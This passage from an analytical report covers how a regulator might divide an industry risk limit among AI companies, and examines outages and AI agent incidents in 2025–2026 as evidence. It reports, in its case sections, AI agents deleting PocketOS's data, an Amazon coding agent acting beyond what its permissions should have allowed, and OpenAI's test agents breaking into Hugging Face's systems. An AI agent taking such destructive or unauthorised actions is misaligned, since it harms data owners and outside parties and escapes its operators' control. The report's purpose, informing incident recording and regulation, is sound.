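A regulator that wants to limit the total risk has to set that limit first and then divide it among the companies. Gan doesn't propose a way to divide it, but his model shows why the sum is the right quantity to control. If the companies' cumulative hazards add up to 0.05, the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%, whichever company causes it. For an event that can happen only once, this holds even if the companies' failures share a cause, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual chances. The sum is less informative for outages, which would also need a limit on how many services one cause may stop, like the rule for reactor modules.

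The simplest division is equal shares. With a total of 0.05, three companies get about 0.017 each. If a fourth joins, each share falls to 0.0125, and the existing companies would have to cut their risk by a quarter because of a decision they didn't make. A regulator could avoid this by keeping part of the total in reserve. It would need a reserve anyway for dangers that can't be assigned to a single company, such as a failure that spreads from one developer's agents to another's. If it reserved 20% of a total of 1 in 10,000 a year, three companies would each have a limit of 1 in 37,500.

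Dividing by size would give larger companies a larger share, perhaps in proportion to their computing power. This suits companies that serve more customers and would lose more by slowing down. It also rewards the companies that grew fastest before the rule began and gives every company a reason to grow further.

Companies could also trade allowances. Suppose that one company can reduce its hazard by 0.005 for $1 billion and another would pay $4 billion for the same reduction. If the first makes the reduction and sells its allowance to the second, the total hazard is unchanged and the industry saves $3 billion. Companies trade air pollution permits this way, but inspectors can measure their emissions. An AI company that underestimated its hazard would appear to have spare allowances, and each one it sold would raise the true total. Trading would be safe only if independent assessors estimated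 every company's hazard by the same method.

Mohammadi's accounts suggest a more flexible arrangement. In one test, each workflow could use up to 60% of the company's budget, but all of them together could never use more than 100%. When one workflow spent heavily, the 60% cap raised the share of another's work that went ahead from 48% to 89%. AI companies could similarly have individual caps that add up to more than the industry's total, because they don't all take their largest risks at the same time. However, the first companies to apply would get the available allowance. Unlike purchasing agents, AI companies compete with each other, so a common pool would give them one more reason to move early. Fixed shares leave some of the allowance unused but don't reward speed.

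Charging companies for risk, instead of limiting it, would not be enough in Gan's model. Even if each company had to account for all the hazard that its research adds, the chance of catastrophe would still be 33%, because the prize for leadership remains. The charge would also have to offset that prize, and the regulator would have to guess how much leadership is worth to each company.

Whatever the division, someone has to measure what each company uses. Gan points out in an earlier paper on risk ceilings that a limit on hazard requires outside assessors to estimate the hazard, while minimum shares of computing power require inspectors to check how a company uses its machines. Checking machine use is easier, but it leaves the risk uncertain. The regulator could convert each company's share of the total into a maximum amount of computing power for stronger models, and lower that maximum when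 assessors find that safety research is falling behind. Companies that agreed on these limits among themselves might break competition law, which is a reason for a public authority to set them.

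## What outages and AI agent failures in 2025 and 2026 show

Most of the numbers in these models are illustrative, so it is useful to check them against actual failures. Several large computer systems failed within a week in November 2026, and earlier that year AI agents deleted one company's data and broke into another company's systems. The table describes six cases.

| Case | Cause | Duration | Reach | Recovery | Role of AI |
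|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud, December 2025 | Disputed | 13 hours in press reports | One service in one region, according to Amazon | Service restored | Disputed |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An AI agent deleted data | More than 30 hours | One company and its customers | The host restored the data from internal backups | The agent carried out the deletion |
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026 | Hidden software defect | Nearly 24 hours | More than 70 countries | Engineers repaired and restarted servers in groups | None, according to Microsoft |
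| US flight stop, 13 November 2026 | Faulty router installation (preliminary) | About 4½ hours | All departures in the country, with few exceptions | Technicians cut off two sites | None found |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November 2026 | Software bug | Not stated | Thousands of customers | Service restored | Disputed |
| Apple, 17 November 2026 | Internal update | Not stated | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | Service restored | Disputed |

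### How Microsoft's servers overloaded each other

Microsoft has published the most detailed account. The servers that failed were gateways, which accept connections from users and pass them on to services such as Exchange Online, the company's email system. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a defect made the gateways freeze under heavy load. A fix for another problem had introduced the defect in July, but it did no harm for more than three months. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explains that the company's tests missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines.

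On 12 November, three ordinary conditions coincided. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service for maintenance. At 1:07 UTC, a routing problem made Microsoft's chat and meeting service, Teams, switch automatically to the gateways that serve Exchange Online. About 15 hours later, North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft says the gateways would have handled this combination without the defect.

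In a simplified example of how this could happen, 100 gateways can each handle one unit of traffic, but the defect freezes any gateway that receives more than 0.9 units. All the numbers except the 14% are invented.

| Situation | Gateways working | Units of traffic | Load on each gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal peak | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Peak with maintenance | 86 | 70 | 0.81 |
| Peak with Teams traffic | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
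| Off-peak with both | 86 | 60 | 0.70 |
| Peak with both | 86 | 80 | 0.93 |
| After ten gateways freeze | 76 | 80 | 1.05 |
| After another 56 freeze | 20 | 80 | 4.00 |

A gateway with the defect freezes at a load of 0.93, which a gateway without it could handle. Microsoft's traffic management then sends the frozen gateway's traffic to the others. This normally protects users from a single failure, but here it raised the load on every remaining gateway, so each failure made the next one more likely. In the contagion models, by contrast, the chance that a failure crosses a link stays the same.

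In Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage, more than 80% of its North American gateway servers were unresponsive within two hours. Microsoft first gave this figure for its gateways in general, but the final report limits it to North America, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. When North American capacity ran out, traffic moved to other regions and overloaded servers there too. Barriers between groups of servers should have stopped this, but a separate fault disabled them.

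Turning away some users early could have kept the service running for the rest. In the example, 86 gateways can safely carry 77.4 units, so refusing about 3% of the traffic would have kept them all running. After ten gateways freeze, the operator has to refuse about 15%, and after 66 freeze, nearly 80%. Grid operators in Texas cut off some customers for the same reason. Microsoft has since added this kind of load shedding to its repair programme, but during the outage its engineers didn't yet know that a defect had lowered the safe load. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that they needed three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic.

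Recovery was slow because restarted servers froze again under the backlog of waiting traffic. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the fix, restart it again and return it to use.

Microsoft runs two gateway systems of different designs. During the outage, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved their traffic to the second one and recovered before Exchange Online did. This supports the earlier calculation that a backup helps most when it doesn't share the main system's faults. But the earlier switch that added to the load was also a move to a backup, and banks that share a backup supplier face the same danger.

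### When the outage ended and what it cost

According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft counts the outage from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC on 13 November, a total of 23 hours and 50 minutes. But Microsoft didn't declare the incident resolved until 4:15 UTC on 14 November, almost 36 hours after it began. Both durations exceed the Texas limit of 12 hours, but a firm with a 24-hour impact tolerance would have stayed within it by the first count and exceeded it by the second. A limit on duration therefore has to specify whether an outage ends when most users can work again, when the backlog has cleared, or when the operator is confident that the fault won't return.

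The outage's reach is harder to measure. About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), but some lost only email and others lost almost nothing, because Teams chats and meetings mostly kept working. In Britain, the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals and affected hundreds of hospitals, surgeries and community health services, some of which cancelled operations. OpenAI and Anthropic had errors in the connectors that let their AI systems read customers' Microsoft email, which shows that an AI product can fail in an outage that AI did not cause.

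Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put the losses at about $7 billion. If this covers all users, the average loss is about $16. That average is useful for estimating expected loss, but it combines the losses of a patient waiting for a cancer referral with those of an office worker who read an email a day late.

Part of the loss may also be permanent. Microsoft's final position is that it delivered all queued business messages, but that some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired. The senders may still have copies, so these messages aren't necessarily lost for good. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) states more broadly that no email was lost. A cancelled operation can also have lasting effects if the patient's condition worsens in the meantime. Recording the whole event as a repairable 24-hour outage would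 miss any such losses. A separate limit on irreversible loss should count them even when the service comes back.

### Why American flights stopped

On 13 November, a flood of data destabilised the network that carries radar and radio signals for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time and reached 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route control centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA halted departures until 8:15 p.m.

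At first, the FAA knew only that two sites, in Arkansas and Texas, were sending about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the preliminary analysis that Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new router in Arkansas on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November without knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation, and the router flooded the network through a backup copper line.

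L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. The maker of the new routers says they "did not fail", according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). All three accounts could be true, since a router can work as designed and still be incompatible with the rest of the network. But each organisation has a reason to prefer its own account. L3Harris earns about $1 billion from maintaining the network, and transport officials have used the failure to support a request for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control.

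Counts of cancelled flights differ by source. The FAA reported about 12,462 cancellations on the day, while Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* also gives the tracking company FlightAware's figure of 9,132. The two may include different kinds of operators, because the FAA's own figure for major airlines is 9,082. Neither figure measures the effect of the halt alone, because some of those flights would have been cancelled anyway. More than 5,000 further cancellations followed on Saturday, so the disruption lasted much longer than the fault.

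The FAA accepted thousands of cancellations from a halt in flights to reduce the chance of a collision. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and controllers landed them with the radar and radio channels that still worked. A limit on outage length would have made flying more dangerous if it had given officials a reason to reopen the airspace early. The same conflict between safety and fast recovery led payment regulators to let operators miss the two-hour recovery target after a cyberattack.

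The record for such halts is also unusually complete, because nobody can overlook one. NDTV Profit notes that the previous nationwide halt was in January 2023, and the one before that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. That makes two technical failures in about 25 years, or one every 12 or 13 years. But even with a complete record, two events are too few for a precise estimate. The true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from once in 100 years to once in three and a half, a factor of about 30.

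### Whether AI caused the November outages

Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause. Bedford said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the flight halt, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). JPMorgan blamed its slow payments and online banking on a software bug in hardware on its own premises. Apple blamed an internal update.

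Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, explained some of the other failures as an indirect effect of AI. In his account, AI tools now find security flaws much faster than before, companies rush to fix them before attackers can use them, and some of the fixes break things. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Warner's office linked botched patches to the banking outages and to a failure at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly gave Congress a similar explanation in a closed meeting, according to three unnamed sources cited in *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026).

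Publicly, the NSA said only that service had deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance. Warner called his assessment preliminary, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*. He did not extend it to the flight halt, which he attributed to physical upgrades, according to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI might have stopped the flights, citing one person in the technology industry whom he wouldn't name, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026). Bedford's later testimony about the router does not support that idea.

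Warner's explanation fits some cases better than others. JPMorgan's bug and Apple's update could have come from a hurried patch, and the companies' short statements neither confirm this nor rule it out. Microsoft's defect also came from a fix, but the company had introduced that fix over several weeks, so it does not seem to have been rushed. At most, the public evidence suggests that AI may have contributed indirectly to the bank and NSA failures.

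If Warner is right, the mechanism could matter more than any single outage. If each patch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, a company that installed one patch a week would have such an outage about once in 190 years. At 100 patches a week, it would have one about every two years, or about one a year if haste doubled the chance per patch. None of these outages would involve a faulty or disobedient AI system, so a limit on harm done by a developer's own models would not cover them.

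Installing fewer patches would not necessarily make systems safer. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that closing a bridge to repair a crack is disruptive but better than a collapse. A failed patch usually causes an outage that engineers can repair, while an attacker who uses an unpatched flaw may steal or destroy something permanently. A company that gives extra weight to permanent losses could therefore reasonably accept more short outages. Warner expects systems to be safer in the end.

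Microsoft wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour, and one of its executives wants urgent security fixes to reach all its servers within an hour of detecting a flaw. These goals may conflict, because a one-hour rollout leaves little time to try the fix on a few servers first. In a recent case, a security fix took five to six days to reach all the servers. But the gradual rollout in July didn't reveal the gateway defect, so going slowly isn't enough if the first servers never face the load that triggers the failure.

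At a congressional hearing, a representative asked Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whether five outages in one week could be a coincidence. Clayton said his gut feeling was that they were. We can't calculate how likely such a coincidence is without knowing how often large outages normally happen. If there are 20 a year and they occur independently, the chance that some week in a year has five or more is about 0.3%, but with 52 a year it is about 17%. Journalists also look harder for outages after a big one, which makes clusters more likely to appear in the news. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) concludes that the failures were probably separate but shared weaknesses, such as ageing equipment and reliance on a few suppliers. The public findings on Microsoft and the FAA fit this view.

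### PocketOS and the loss that wasn't permanent

In April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete data belonging to PocketOS, a software company. The data seemed to be permanently lost until the company that hosted it found that it could restore the data from its internal backups. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

On the first day, an investigator would probably have classified the event as an irreversible loss, like failure C on a small scale. Two days later, it had turned out to be a long outage, closer to failure B. The data had been recoverable the whole time, but PocketOS didn't know it. People often judge whether a loss is irreversible before they have identified every means of recovery, and they tend to do this when they are under the most pressure.

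The word "available" in the definition of an irreversible loss should therefore cover different means of recovery before and after an incident. Beforehand, an operator should count only the means it can rely on, but afterward the count should include anything that works, even if the victim learns of it late. PocketOS could not have included the host's backups in its plans unless the host had promised to keep them and restore them on request. The same deletion can thus count as irreversible in a risk assessment and as reversible in an incident record.

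The difference affects how much an operator should spend on prevention. On Xu and colleagues' irreversibility scale, the deletion by PocketOS's agent would have scored as permanent based on what the company knew, but lower, as restorable, based on what the host could do. Software that decides whether to stop an agent must score a deletion before it happens, so it should use the higher score until someone has tested the recovery.

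One successful recovery is also weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Even if hosts could restore such data in only 5% of cases, the first widely known case would have a 1 in 20 chance of ending in recovery.

A more careful record would initially describe the loss as "not recovered after 12 hours" instead of "irreversible", and list the recovery methods already tried. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend this kind of wording for much larger disasters. The investigator could then update the entry as attempts succeed or fail. The same wording would suit reports under the EU's two-day deadline for irreversible disruptions.

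A separate problem is that the deletion happened too quickly for review to stop the agent. Recovery took at least 12,000 times as long as the damage. An operator can easily measure how quickly an agent can cause harm before anything goes wrong. Measuring recovery requires a rehearsal in which staff delete a copy of the data and find out who can restore it and how fast.

### Amazon, Hugging Face and the question of responsibility

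Whether the Amazon outage counts as an AI agent failure depends on how people divide responsibility between an agent and its user. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's AI coding agents had been involved in a 13-hour interruption of an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. Amazon replied that AI was not to blame and that the cause was user error, because an employee's access permissions were misconfigured. It also said that the interruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region in mainland China.

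The two accounts differ less about what happened than about whether to call it an AI incident. When an agent takes a destructive action that its permissions should have blocked, the agent's action and the faulty permissions are both necessary causes. An incident database would record an AI incident if it followed the press, but not if it followed the operator. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has an interest in not blaming the AI, and journalists have an interest in a more striking story.

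It would be more useful to record facts that both sides can check: whether an agent took the final action, what permissions it had, whether a person approved the action, and how long anyone had to stop it. A regulator could then count every case where an agent with excessive permissions did damage, whatever the company called it. The same record would work for PocketOS.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 raises a different issue, because it harmed a company outside the developer's control. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for many other developers. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its report on the incident.

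A criterion that protects only a developer's customers would not cover this breach, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. A limit that applies at release would not cover it either, because OpenAI had not released the agents to the public as a product. As with the reactors at Fukushima, the count also depends on the unit, since the breach was one event but involved about 700 agents. Counting events is right for estimating how often such a breach happens, and counting agents is right for estimating how far a shared fault can spread.

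### What incident records leave out

These cases are a poor sample of all failures. A company cannot hide a global email outage, but it can restore a deleted database without telling anyone. Microsoft first published its preliminary report on a page that only account administrators could open, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). JPMorgan and Apple gave brief statements.

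Selective reporting can distort the share of losses that are permanent. Suppose AI agents delete 100 databases in a year and the owners recover 80 of them.

| What companies make public | Recovered cases known | Permanent cases known | Apparent share of permanent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 5% of recovered cases, 50% of permanent ones | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| 50% of recovered cases, 5% of permanent ones | 40 | 1 | 2% |

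The second row could result if only victims with nothing left to lose complain in public. The third could result if companies publicize successful rescues and settle the worst cases privately. The published cases don't show which row applies. A duty to report incidents would reduce the problem, and Warner's proposed law includes one for serious AI safety and security incidents. But companies would still decide which incidents were serious unless the law set a clear trigger, such as NIS2's 30-minute outage threshold for cloud providers.

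Another gap is exposure, the number of chances there were for something to go wrong. The PocketOS deletion is one event, but nobody publishes how many times agents with similar permissions worked on live databases that year. One such deletion per million tasks might be acceptable for a repairable loss, while one per thousand would be alarming. AI developers and cloud hosts already log agents' actions for billing, so they could publish totals by type of action and level of permission without revealing customers' data.

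Causes also take time to establish, and the published explanation can change after news coverage ends. Microsoft attributed the missing 14% of its gateway capacity to an "unrelated issue" in its preliminary report and to planned maintenance in its final one. The explanation of the flight halt changed from two suspicious sites to a specific installation in 18 days, and it is still preliminary. A database compiled in the first week would contain several errors that might never be corrected. Reports of trouble at other banks during the JPMorgan outage may also have been wrong, because customers of those banks had problems when they dealt with JPMorgan. Counting public complaints would have made one failure look like several.

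Records of past failures are weak evidence about how often losses that have never happened will occur. If 20 large AI services ran throughout 2025 and 2026 without a permanent loss, the true frequency of such losses could still plausibly be more than 600 times that of failure C. Counting more repairable outages wouldn't help much, because permanent losses may have different causes. Microsoft's gateway failure is useful evidence about overload, but weak evidence about the chance that someone deletes every copy of a model or an archive.

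Incident records are more useful for finding warning signs. Isolated gateways failed in some regions during the 15 hours before Microsoft's main outage, and the router technician in Arkansas failed at his first attempt more than three weeks before the flight halt. These failures happen more often than disasters, so an operator can count them and investigate when the number rises. This helps only if someone is willing to treat them as warnings. Lamanna reportedly said that the component at the centre of the Microsoft outage had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures".
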